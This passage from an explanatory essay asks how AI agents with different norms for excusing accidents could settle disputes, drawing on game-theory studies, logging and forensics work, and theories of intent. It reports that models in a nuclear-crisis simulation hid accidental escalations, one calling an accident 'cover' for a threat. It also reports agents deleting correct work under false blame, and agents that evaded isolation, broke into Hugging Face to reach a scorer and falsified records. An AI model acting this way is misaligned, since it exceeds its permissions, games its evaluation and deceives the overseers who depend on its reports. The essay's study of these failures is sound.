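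Punishment wasn't always evidence of a norm in these games, because agents also zapped rivals to get at the fruit. The researchers had to stop training the classifier after a fixed period, because otherwise the group's earnings fell. They suggest that once agents stop a disapproved behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may no longer recognise it as disapproved. An agent might forget a norm of excusing accidents in the same way, since accidents are rare from the start.

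*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a punishment as a signal to the punished agent and to everyone who sees or hears of it. Current language models make little use of such signals. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or similar place where everyone but the newcomer knew an arbitrary rule, such as which exit to use. A red cross marked anyone who broke it. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the rule and then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

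Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded in 90.7%. The models learned most from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep away from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only when it was punished for its own move. When the researchers trained a small model on some rules and tested it on others, its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

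A courier with these weaknesses would learn the storekeeper's rule mainly by having accidents, so a written rule would help it more than a shared record would. However, every agent in Li and colleagues' simulations was subject to the same fixed rule, which made no exception for accidents.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), an agent learned norms without any punishments. It watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and used Bayes' rule to update its belief in each of 68 possible norms. With five norms in force, it identified 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were actually in force.

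The learner had particular trouble with a rule that farmers must pay the agents who clean the river. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The learner often took these failures as evidence that no such rule existed, so its confidence in the rule was only 0.4 at the end. An agent that watched the courier fail to move the crates could likewise conclude that moving them was optional. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan recommend that agents learn to distinguish an unintentional failure from the absence of a norm.

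Their learner also assumes that everyone follows the same norms. At a depot with both strict and excusing agents, it would combine evidence from both groups into a single belief that might describe neither. Keeping a separate estimate for each partner would avoid this, but each estimate would be based on fewer accidents.

### Inferring whether a refusal was a mistake

An agent that excuses accidents also has to recognise them. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move had a small chance, ε, of being reversed. Their agent knows ε, estimates what its partner meant to do, and learns how the partner responds to different outcomes.

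If this agent considers one round at a time, it treats a refusal as a probable mistake only if it was already more than 1 − ε sure that its partner would try to cooperate. It needs more trust in its partner when accidents are rarer, because this threshold rises from 90% when 10% of moves go wrong to 99% when only 1% do.

The agent that inferred intentions did better against tit-for-tat than a similar agent that looked only at actual moves. Two such intention-inferring agents also cooperated well when 5% of moves went wrong. But as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%, the share of rounds in which both cooperated fell sharply, to 25%. A few mistakes led each agent to trust the other less and retaliate more, and the retaliation seemed to confirm the distrust. These agents disagreed about the facts rather than about whether to excuse a mistake.

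Agents may also learn to stop forgiving. In simulations from *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents that all learned at the same rate ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied, the faster learners stopped forgiving first, but some slower ones kept forgiving, and the population eventually settled on generous tit-for-tat.

### Explaining why an agent broke a rule

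Agents could also explain their reasons instead of leaving others to infer them. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, simulated societies of up to 1,000 agents that decided whether to answer their owners' phone calls. Some norms conflicted, such as ignoring calls in a meeting and answering urgent calls from family. An agent that answered during a meeting told nearby agents who was calling and whether the call was urgent. Those agents worked out what they would have done in its place and judged it accordingly.

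Once the agents had gained experience, observers considered 82% to 83% of actions acceptable in societies where agents explained themselves, compared with 61% to 64% where agents learned only from punishments and about 52% where they followed fixed rules. Agents that explained themselves also scored nearly twice as high on satisfaction as those that learned only from punishments, but part of this difference came from the scoring. In the other societies, a call answered in a library always took 1 point from each neighbour. In a society with explanations, it gave a neighbour 1 point if that neighbour would have answered too.

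These agents broke a rule deliberately and defended their choice, so in Austin's terms they offered justifications rather than excuses. The same test might not satisfy a strict agent after an accident, even if that agent accepted that it would have failed in the same way. To avoid a spiral, one of the agents would have to revise its norm. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) describes agents that come closer to this, using explanations both to decide on punishments and to identify alternative norms.

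An agent that learns which explanations work may also learn to abuse them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) considers how learning agents can acquire exceptions to a norm, and how to stop them from gaming their rewards in ways that undermine the norm. A courier that learned that dead batteries go unpunished might stop charging them, or falsely claim that they had died. Ajmeri and colleagues left deception for later research; their agents always told the truth, so none had to check whether a call was really urgent.

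## How do language-model agents handle accidents?

Many companies now build agents on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such an agent may have no explicit excuse norm, but it still has to respond when an accident happens. Researchers have studied how models treat a partner that can make mistakes, whether they admit their own accidents, how they make amends and whether they accept blame for harm they didn't cause. None of these studies paired a model that excuses accidents with one that doesn't, so they apply only indirectly to the courier and the storekeeper.

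### Telling a model that its partner can make mistakes

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection, in effect playing the grim trigger strategy. It behaved the same way when the researchers relabelled the options, changed their order or replaced points with dollars.

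The researchers then told GPT-4 exactly what the program would do. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. It seems to have retaliated once and then stopped, as the storekeeper would.

The researchers never said that the first defection was a mistake. GPT-4 gave its partner the benefit of the doubt, and it might have done the same for a partner that defected on purpose. The experiment also used a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, set to give its most likely answer every time, so each wording provided little more evidence than a single game would. The experiment shows that a sentence about mistakes can change how a model treats its partner, but it doesn't show how often current models would forgive a mistake.

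At the depot, each company writes its own agent's instructions. If one company's instructions mention that partners make mistakes and the other's don't, two copies of the same model could follow different norms for excusing accidents.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built accidents into a simulated nuclear crisis. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. On every turn, each leader announced a move and privately chose the real one, so a leader could bluff. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

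The simulation could replace any move at the nuclear end of the list with one that was one to three steps harsher. The probability of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how likely the model thought a miscalculation was. The side whose move was replaced learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the harsher move.

Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the affected model to consider telling its opponent, which it could have done in a public statement. No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended.

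Some models saw an advantage in keeping quiet about their accidents. Claude noted privately that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent might see both as part of one plan. GPT-5.2 and Gemini each reasoned that an accident had made them look more reckless than they were, and that they could use that impression. In two games, an accident turned GPT-5.2's move into all-out nuclear war. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

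Payne suggests that the models may have judged that ambiguity served their interests, or that they may be poor at this kind of communication. They had reasons to stay silent, because one side's gain was the other's loss and in several scenarios they were told that looking weak would be disastrous. The courier, by contrast, gains 2 on every day of cooperation and could lose that gain if the storekeeper mistook a dead battery for hostility. An agent that depends on its partner may therefore be more willing to admit an accident than these models were.

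Payne also argues that the models misread their opponents' accidents as deliberate. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. He quotes two examples but doesn't count how often the models made this error. GPT-5.2 responded to one of Claude's accidents by describing a "consistent escalation bias", and Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns.

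Gemini's complaint was probably justified. Even if 15% of Claude's moves went wrong, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns would be only about 0.2%, so Claude had almost certainly chosen some of those escalations. Claude also went further than it had announced on 60% to 70% of its moves in the middle and upper nuclear range. At the simulation's accident rates, accidents could explain at most about a quarter of these cases, so an opponent that assumed Claude meant to escalate would usually have been right.

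The game's design also made misreading more likely. Each model saw a list of its opponent's recent moves next to the announced ones, with a label for any major escalation beyond the stated intent. The list didn't distinguish accidents from deliberate escalation, and the worst cases stayed in the model's memory as betrayals long after ordinary moves had dropped out. Claude might have struggled to convince an opponent that an escalation was an accident, because the opponent had no record to check.

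These disagreements were about facts. Whether an opponent was strict or willing to excuse accidents, it would have seen only a harsher move than the one announced, and wouldn't have known there was anything to excuse. The games therefore can't show how different excuse norms interact, and Payne didn't vary those norms. But they do show that an excuse norm doesn't protect an agent that hides its accidents.

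It is also unclear whether an admission would have helped, because no opponent ever learned of an accident. An admission alone might not have been enough. The list of moves included eight concessions, but no model chose one in any game, so none used a concession to make up for an accident.

### Apologies and compensation

In Payne's games, the models could have apologised but didn't. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether they wanted to apologise. In each trial, the researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise, with a message of up to 30 words. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also offer to take over some of its partner's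 penalty points as compensation.

The trials that most resemble the depot case are those in which one copy, the offender, had defected while its partner cooperated. The offender received no penalty, and the partner received a penalty of 10 points. The table shows what happened after an apology. The first two results columns come from the experiment without compensation, and the other three come from the experiment with compensation.

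| Model | Offender cooperated | Partner cooperated | Offender offered compensation | Both cooperated after compensation | Both cooperated after apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 | Only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | No trials |

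An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a reliable sign that the offender would cooperate next. Both models nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral's apologies were much less reliable. It usually apologised even when only its partner had defected, and when only Mistral had defected, it cooperated next only about half the time. When both copies had defected, Mistral cooperated more often if it didn't apologise (94%) than if it did (49%).

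The reasons the models gave were no better a guide to whether they would cooperate. When offenders that could see an earlier round gave repairing trust as their reason, both copies cooperated in 74% of Claude's trials but only 23% of Mistral's.

Gemini provides the best evidence that compensation helps. Its offenders always cooperated after apologising, whether or not they paid, but their partners cooperated in all eight trials with compensation and only four of the 22 without it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Gemini chose when to pay, so something else about those eight trials may have made cooperation more likely. Claude's results point the other way, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Mistral paid every time, but its partner still defected in 29 of 30 trials.

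A strict agent might also have found the compensation too small. The offender could have taken over all 10 of its partner's points, but on average it took over between 3.5 (Mistral) and 5 (Gemini). In the depot example, the courier would be offering to pay for at most half the glass. The compensation was also nominal, because it changed only the penalties shown to the models before the last choice, and the experiment then ended.

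An offender in the experiment could pay only if it also apologised, so it couldn't make a no-fault payment. Such a payment could matter to an excusing agent like the courier, which might be willing to pay for the glass but not to say it did wrong.

Some defections that look like retaliation may have been mistakes about the rules. The options had neutral labels, A for defection and B for cooperation. Claude sometimes proposed that both copies "cooperate" by choosing A. After one such proposal, which included two points of compensation, both copies defected. If the partner believed the proposal, it might have chosen A thinking that it was cooperating.

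The models still differed greatly in how they treated an offender. In the second experiment, after a partner defected against it, a copy of Mistral defected in the next round in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. Two companies that chose different models could therefore have agents that respond very differently to the same harm, even though neither company meant to choose an excuse norm.

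But these figures don't show what would happen if GPT-5.5 played against Mistral, because each model played only against a copy of itself. The researchers also told the offender that it had chosen to defect, so the harm wasn't an accident and the offender had no honest excuse to offer. A model that retaliates against a deliberate defection may still excuse an accidental one.

The missing experiment, in which strict and excusing players can retaliate after a computer error, would be easier to run with language models than with people. Researchers could instruct one agent to excuse accidents and the other to retaliate for any harm. Running the same test without those instructions would show whether models already differ in how readily they excuse accidents.

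### Confessing to harm the agent did not cause

An apology is often also an admission of fault. If the courier apologizes for the broken glass, the storekeeper will probably conclude that the courier broke it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* that language-model agents often accept blame for problems they didn't cause.

The researchers built 365 tasks in which an agent's work was already correct. In some, the agent had just finished and checked the work itself, while in others it took over earlier work with a record of the reasons for it. The agent then saw a claim, in a message or a file, that the work had caused a later problem. It could find evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in an outside system it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

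Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Agents accepted at least some of the blame in 3.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest share, and 69% with Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model that had the highest. The share was 9% for Claude Opus 5, 29% for Grok 4.5 and 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another language model scored the runs, and its judgments of whether the agent had accepted blame matched those of human experts in 85% of the runs the experts checked.

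Suppose the storekeeper thinks there is a 50% chance that the courier broke the glass, and the courier then confesses. Mao and colleagues tested only false accusations, so assume that the courier would confess to 95% of the accidents it really caused. If it also confesses to 41% of those it didn't cause, the probability that it broke the glass is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.41) = 0.70.

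With a false-confession rate of 3.5%, the probability would be 0.96. A confession could thus be nearly conclusive from one agent but leave a good deal of doubt from another.

The name of the model isn't enough to judge an agent's confession. Grok 4.5 accepted false blame in 29% of runs in Claude Code but 43% in OpenCode, a similar program. Agents did the most damage to correct work when someone in authority, such as a team lead, pressured them. When the accusation appeared in the project's background files, they accepted it and made a harmful change in about 40% of runs.

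A false accusation can also cause a real accident, because the agent may try to fix something that wasn't broken. Across the 14 models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs. In one task, a manager wrongly blamed a website's security setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the site needed the setting and that no replacement was available, but deleted it anyway, which cut off secure access. Similarly, the storekeeper might wrongly blame the courier's inventory for missing glassware. If the courier then changed the inventory to list full crates as empty, the courier could crush those crates the next day.

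When the stronger models damaged correct work, they had usually already found and cited the evidence supporting that work. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the damaging change.

Payne's models never admitted to real accidents, while many of these agents confessed to harm they hadn't caused. Much of the difference may be because Payne's models were facing an enemy, whereas these agents were mostly hearing from colleagues and managers. The storekeeper is neither an enemy nor the courier's manager, so it is hard to say which error the courier would be more likely to make. An accident procedure that relied on admissions would have to allow for both false confessions and failures to admit real accidents.

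The accusations in these tasks were about whether the agent's work had caused a problem, not whether the agent had meant to cause one, and no accuser retaliated. But false confessions could still worsen the mismatch at the depot. If the courier confessed to breaking glass that a third agent had broken, a strict storekeeper would treat the confession as grounds for retaliation.

Mao and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage, using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four programs. One remedy was a standing instruction not to undo verified work without new evidence that the agent could check for itself. It reduced false confessions from 39% to 17% of runs, and damage from 42% to 13%. The other remedies blocked the harmful action. The most effective one stopped the agent's next irreversible step if the agent showed signs of giving in to an accusation or ignoring the evidence, which reduced damage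 to 11% of runs.

The instruction could cause errors at the depot. A courier trained to demand evidence it can check might reject a true accusation if the only camera footage of it breaking the glass belonged to the storekeeper. The researchers suggest also testing true accusations to measure how often this happens.

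## Can an agent prove that the harm it caused was accidental?

Language-model agents sometimes keep quiet about real accidents and sometimes confess to harm they didn't cause, so the storekeeper needs records, not just the courier's account, to settle a dispute. Suppose the courier crushes the forty crates of glassware, which stood where it wanted to park, and says its inventory listed them as empty packaging. The storekeeper suspects that the courier knew about the glass and that somebody changed the inventory afterwards.

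A disagreement about whether harm was accidental is a factual one. The relevant research comes mostly from computer security and formal theories of intention. None of it involves agents with different excuse norms, so it can show only whether two agents could agree on what happened.

### How a log reveals tampering

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint as the first.

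*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and links its log entries into a chain. Each entry stores a sequence number, the previous entry's fingerprint and its own fingerprint, which the system computes from everything else in the entry. The courier's log might look like this, with invented three-character fingerprints instead of the usual 64-character ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
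|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:14:02. Inventory lists the crates in bay 4 as empty | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | 9:14:05. Courier decides to crush the crates instead of driving round them | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | 9:14:31. Courier crushes the crates | e40 | 92b |

If somebody changed "empty" to "full" in entry 1, its fingerprint would no longer be 7c1. Entry 2 would still contain 7c1, so anyone who recomputed the chain would find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would leave a gap in the numbering, and entry 3 would refer to a fingerprint that no longer matches any entry.

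The chain alone doesn't protect the storekeeper against the courier's own company. Whoever controls the whole log can change entry 1 and recompute every later fingerprint, producing a new, consistent chain. To make such a change detectable, the courier can send the latest fingerprint, 92b, to an outside party as soon as it writes entry 3. A rewritten chain would end in a different fingerprint that doesn't match the outside copy.

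Digital signatures show who wrote an entry. The courier signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the storekeeper can't forge entries in the courier's name. But the company could still sign a new version a week later. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for sealing records of what agents did that addresses this with a trusted timestamp. An outside service signs the entry's fingerprint together with the time, without seeing the entry. These methods are well established, and Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, uses a related one across the internet.

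Independent witnesses can check the logs too. *AUDITA* (2026) describes PeerReview, an earlier system in which computers sign every message and record it in a tamper-evident log that witnesses audit. When the witnesses detect a fault, they can prove which computer was responsible, and a computer that worked correctly can always refute a false accusation. If the depot's inventory service signed its reply at 9:14:02, the courier could show that it hadn't invented the reply.

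All this can show that nobody altered an entry, but not that the entry was true when the courier wrote it. Trusted hardware narrows this gap. It is a processor with a protected area that even the machine's owner can't easily alter, and a built-in key that signs a statement identifying the program running there. If the courier's logging program ran in that area, its company couldn't secretly swap it for one that wrote "empty" whenever the inventory showed "full". But the hardware wouldn't detect that a working camera was pointing the wrong way. *NovaFabric* mentions a system called Atlas that combines trusted hardware with public logs, but Atlas documents how developers build a model, not what an agent does afterwards.

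### Tracing an agent to its operator

Everybody at the depot knows who runs the courier, but in other settings the victim may not know whose agent caused the harm. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that Hugging Face could detect and reconstruct the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified the operator. The link to OpenAI, which had been testing the agents, emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

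An accident is hard to prove because the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the agent's language model. The victim sees what the agent did but not which account was behind it. The company logs each account's calls to the model but doesn't see what the agent does with the answers.

Chocron and colleagues suggest using a marker to link an agent to the account running it. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference code, into something the agent is about to read. The model's host then searches a narrow window of its logs for that phrase and finds the account. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator wasn't trying to hide. It works only if the agent is still reading material the investigator can change, and it doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own machines.

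Finding the operator doesn't settle whether the harm was an accident. Chocron and colleagues call a harm unintentional if the operator didn't seek it, even if the agent did. In one of their examples, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-inducing messages work and ends up harassing customers. The company could truthfully say that it didn't intend this, but the agent chose the messages for their effect. Two agents that agree to excuse accidents would still have to agree on whose intention counts.

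### What the records can settle

"It was an accident" is too vague to check against a log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that before anyone checks a claim about an agent against the evidence, somebody must specify the rule that applies, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim (including who writes them), and how to judge the claim from those records. The evidence then supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecidable.

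One teaching example is a firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the records support the claim because the logs written separately by the agent, the mail gateway and the server that grants permissions all agree. For a second email, the agent recorded a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server has no matching permission. This contradicts the claim, provided the server's log is complete. The server's log covering a third email was lost in a storage migration, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

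The courier's plea combines two claims of this kind. The first is that the inventory service listed the crates as empty at 9:14, which the service's signed log could confirm. The second is that nothing else the courier received showed glass in the crates. This is much harder to support, because it needs a record of every message and camera image the courier received. A hash chain doesn't help, since an image that the courier never logged leaves no gap in the numbering. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking an agent's log against an independent record that every relevant event must reach, such as the mail gateway's. At the depot, a separate device could store whatever the camera sends.

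A good log can therefore show what information the courier received, which software and settings it was running, which options it listed and what it did. According to Zhao and colleagues, it can't show intent. Even a complete record of an approval doesn't reveal what the approver understood or meant. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses, but it doesn't specify which records settle a given claim.

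### A formal test of intent

Intent has to be inferred, and one way to do it is to ask what the agent would have done if its choice had made no difference to the harm. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes, roughly, that the agent intended the harm if it would have acted differently in that case.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the idea of intent. Suppose an agent chose action a and outcome o followed. Now imagine that another action, a′, was also certain to produce o. If this would make a′ just as good for the agent, then the agent intended o.

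In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to collect it. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

This is too generous for the depot. A courier that cleared a parking space knowing it would smash the glass would get the same verdict as Bob gets for the car, but a side effect that an agent foresaw is not an accident. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to two formal definitions of intent. The term comes from criminal law and covers harm that someone did not aim at but knew would almost certainly follow. A judge therefore has to ask both whether the courier wanted to break the glass and whether it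 knew it would.

Three invented couriers show how these questions work together. Crushing the crates costs each of them 1 in time.

- The mistaken courier gains 2 from the parking space and loses 40 if the glass breaks.
- The indifferent courier also gains 2 from the space but doesn't care about the glass.
- The hostile courier has no use for the space but gains 5 if the glass breaks.

The table shows what each would do under different beliefs.

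| Courier | Believes the crates are empty | Believes they hold glass | Believes they hold glass that will break anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Crushes them | Leaves them | Crushes them |
| Indifferent | Crushes them | Crushes them | Crushes them |
| Hostile | Leaves them | Crushes them | Leaves them |

The last column applies Ward and colleagues' test. Only the hostile courier would crush crates it believes hold glass but leave them alone if the glass were going to break anyway. The middle column separates the mistaken courier from the indifferent one. If an indifferent courier really believed the crates were empty, the damage was still an accident, although the storekeeper would have good reason to worry about further damage.

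A motive doesn't prove intent either. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend to kill him in this way. Similarly, the courier could have wanted the crates out of the way and still hit them by accident.

When the agent is software, an investigator can run the experiment. *AUDITA* proposes recording a fingerprint of the model and the random seed behind its chance choices, which would help someone repeat a run. The investigator could restart a copy of the courier at 9:14 and change only the inventory, from "empty" to "full". If the copy drove round the crates, that would support the courier's plea.

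Such a test wouldn't be conclusive. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test matches their definition of intent only for an agent that makes the best choice in every variation and changes its behaviour only to gain something. A language model might also react to the wording of the new inventory, or detect that it was being tested.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for analysing a harm afterwards. A simple measure of this kind would compare the courier's chance of hitting the crates, p, with the lowest and highest chances that any driving could produce in the same conditions:

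(p − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

A result near 0 means the courier drove as if it were trying to miss the crates, and a result near 1 means it drove as if it were aiming at them. When p is 1% and the lowest and highest chances are 0.1% and 90%, the result is 0.01. But a courier that rammed the crates on purpose once in every hundred trips would get about the same result. The investigator should therefore estimate p for the situation just before the crash, not for an average trip.

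If the lowest and highest chances were almost equal, perhaps because of ice, the courier had little control, and the result would be weak evidence about whether the harm was accidental. This fits Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), under which an agent can intend an action only if it could have done something else.

If no copy is available to rerun, the investigator must infer the agent's goals from what it did. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a program that does this in a simulation. The program saw the first half of an agent's path and inferred the agent's desires and beliefs. The researchers then changed one of these and asked the program which goal the agent would now pursue. The correct goal was among the program's top five answers in 33% to 47% of cases. That is well above chance but much too unreliable for assigning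 blame.

### Does written reasoning show the real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text could provide more direct evidence of intent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests how closely the text is connected to the action. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning during a grid task, added a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct, and then made it choose immediately.

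The model switched to the suggested move every time when it had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. The text clearly influences the model's choice, so it isn't just a story made up afterwards. But the experiment doesn't show that the text includes every influence, and the model sometimes kept a strong preference despite a sentence that contradicted it.

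The text is also hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can make reasonable guesses about what an animal wants, but researchers disagree about whether a language model has any drives and what they might be. The most convincing sign of deception is an action that contradicts a stated belief. If the courier wrote that the crates were empty but first moved its own fragile goods away from them, the storekeeper would be right to doubt what it wrote.

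The courier also has a reason to write an innocent explanation if it expects the storekeeper to read it. In Payne's nuclear simulation, Claude wrote openly about using an accident as cover, but in private notes that its opponent never saw.

### Judging motive in the Hugging Face attack

Investigators faced these problems after the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared.

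OpenAI had given the agents computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 communicated anyway, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to get a passing score without completing them.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the automated scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

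The reasoning also showed that agents knew they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, which suggests that the others could have done the same.

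By Ward and colleagues' test, the agents intended the break-in as a means of getting information. They don't seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face, but they knew they were entering its systems without authorisation. So the attack was not an accident on their part, even though OpenAI never intended it.

Agents falsified parts of the record of their actions, but the investigators saw no similar interest in disguising their written reasoning. This is some evidence that such reasoning can be candid. But the agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read it. An agent might be less frank if it expected a partner to decide whether to retaliate based on its reasoning.

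### When the accused keeps the records

Wijk and colleagues relied on records from the company whose agents they were judging. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, limited them to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They couldn't question or rerun the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

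The investigators first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-check, although here both records came from OpenAI.

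About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications. They had too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. A judge built on the same model as the courier might also adopt the courier's viewpoint.

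In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. METR wants investigators to look for causes in a model's training as well, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few accidents would justify the expense of such an investigation. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free.

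A company may have good reasons to keep its logs private. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes that an operator keep sensitive records to itself and publish only their fingerprints. The courier's company could then show the storekeeper the three entries about the crates, and the storekeeper could check them against the fingerprints published that morning without seeing any customer's orders. *aiAuthZ* can also erase the private contents of old entries while leaving the chain checkable.

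The company would still choose what to reveal. If it withheld entry 2, the numbering would show that something was missing but not what. A neutral examiner could read the entry and report only the part that matters to the dispute. But if the company had lost the entry, the verdict might have to be "undecidable". If the depot treated every undecidable case as an accident, the courier could easily pass off deliberate harm as accidental by losing its records.

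Suppose none of this goes wrong. The inventory service's signed reply matches the courier's log, and the outside timestamps confirm both. The complete camera record shows only closed crates, and when the inventory lists the crates as full, a copy of the courier drives round them. The storekeeper now accepts that the courier made a genuine mistake.

If the storekeeper excused accidents and had only doubted the courier's story, the dispute would be over, unless the storekeeper thought a careful courier would have opened a crate. A strict storekeeper, which doesn't excuse accidents, would send the same bill as before.

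## Who decides what an agent should have foreseen when capabilities differ?

A storekeeper that excuses blameless mistakes might still blame a courier for crushing forty crates, because it thinks a careful courier would have opened one first. This could lead to the same quarrel as a disagreement about whether to excuse blameless mistakes at all, since an agent that could not have seen a danger will think it unjust to be punished for missing it. Courts decide such complaints under negligence law, and they have long had to judge people who see more or less than others do.

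### The reasonable person

A court decides whether somebody was negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, so a person who did their best can still be negligent. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire, and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyer argued that he had used his best judgment and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest intelligence, but the judges refused to let the standard vary with each person's judgment.

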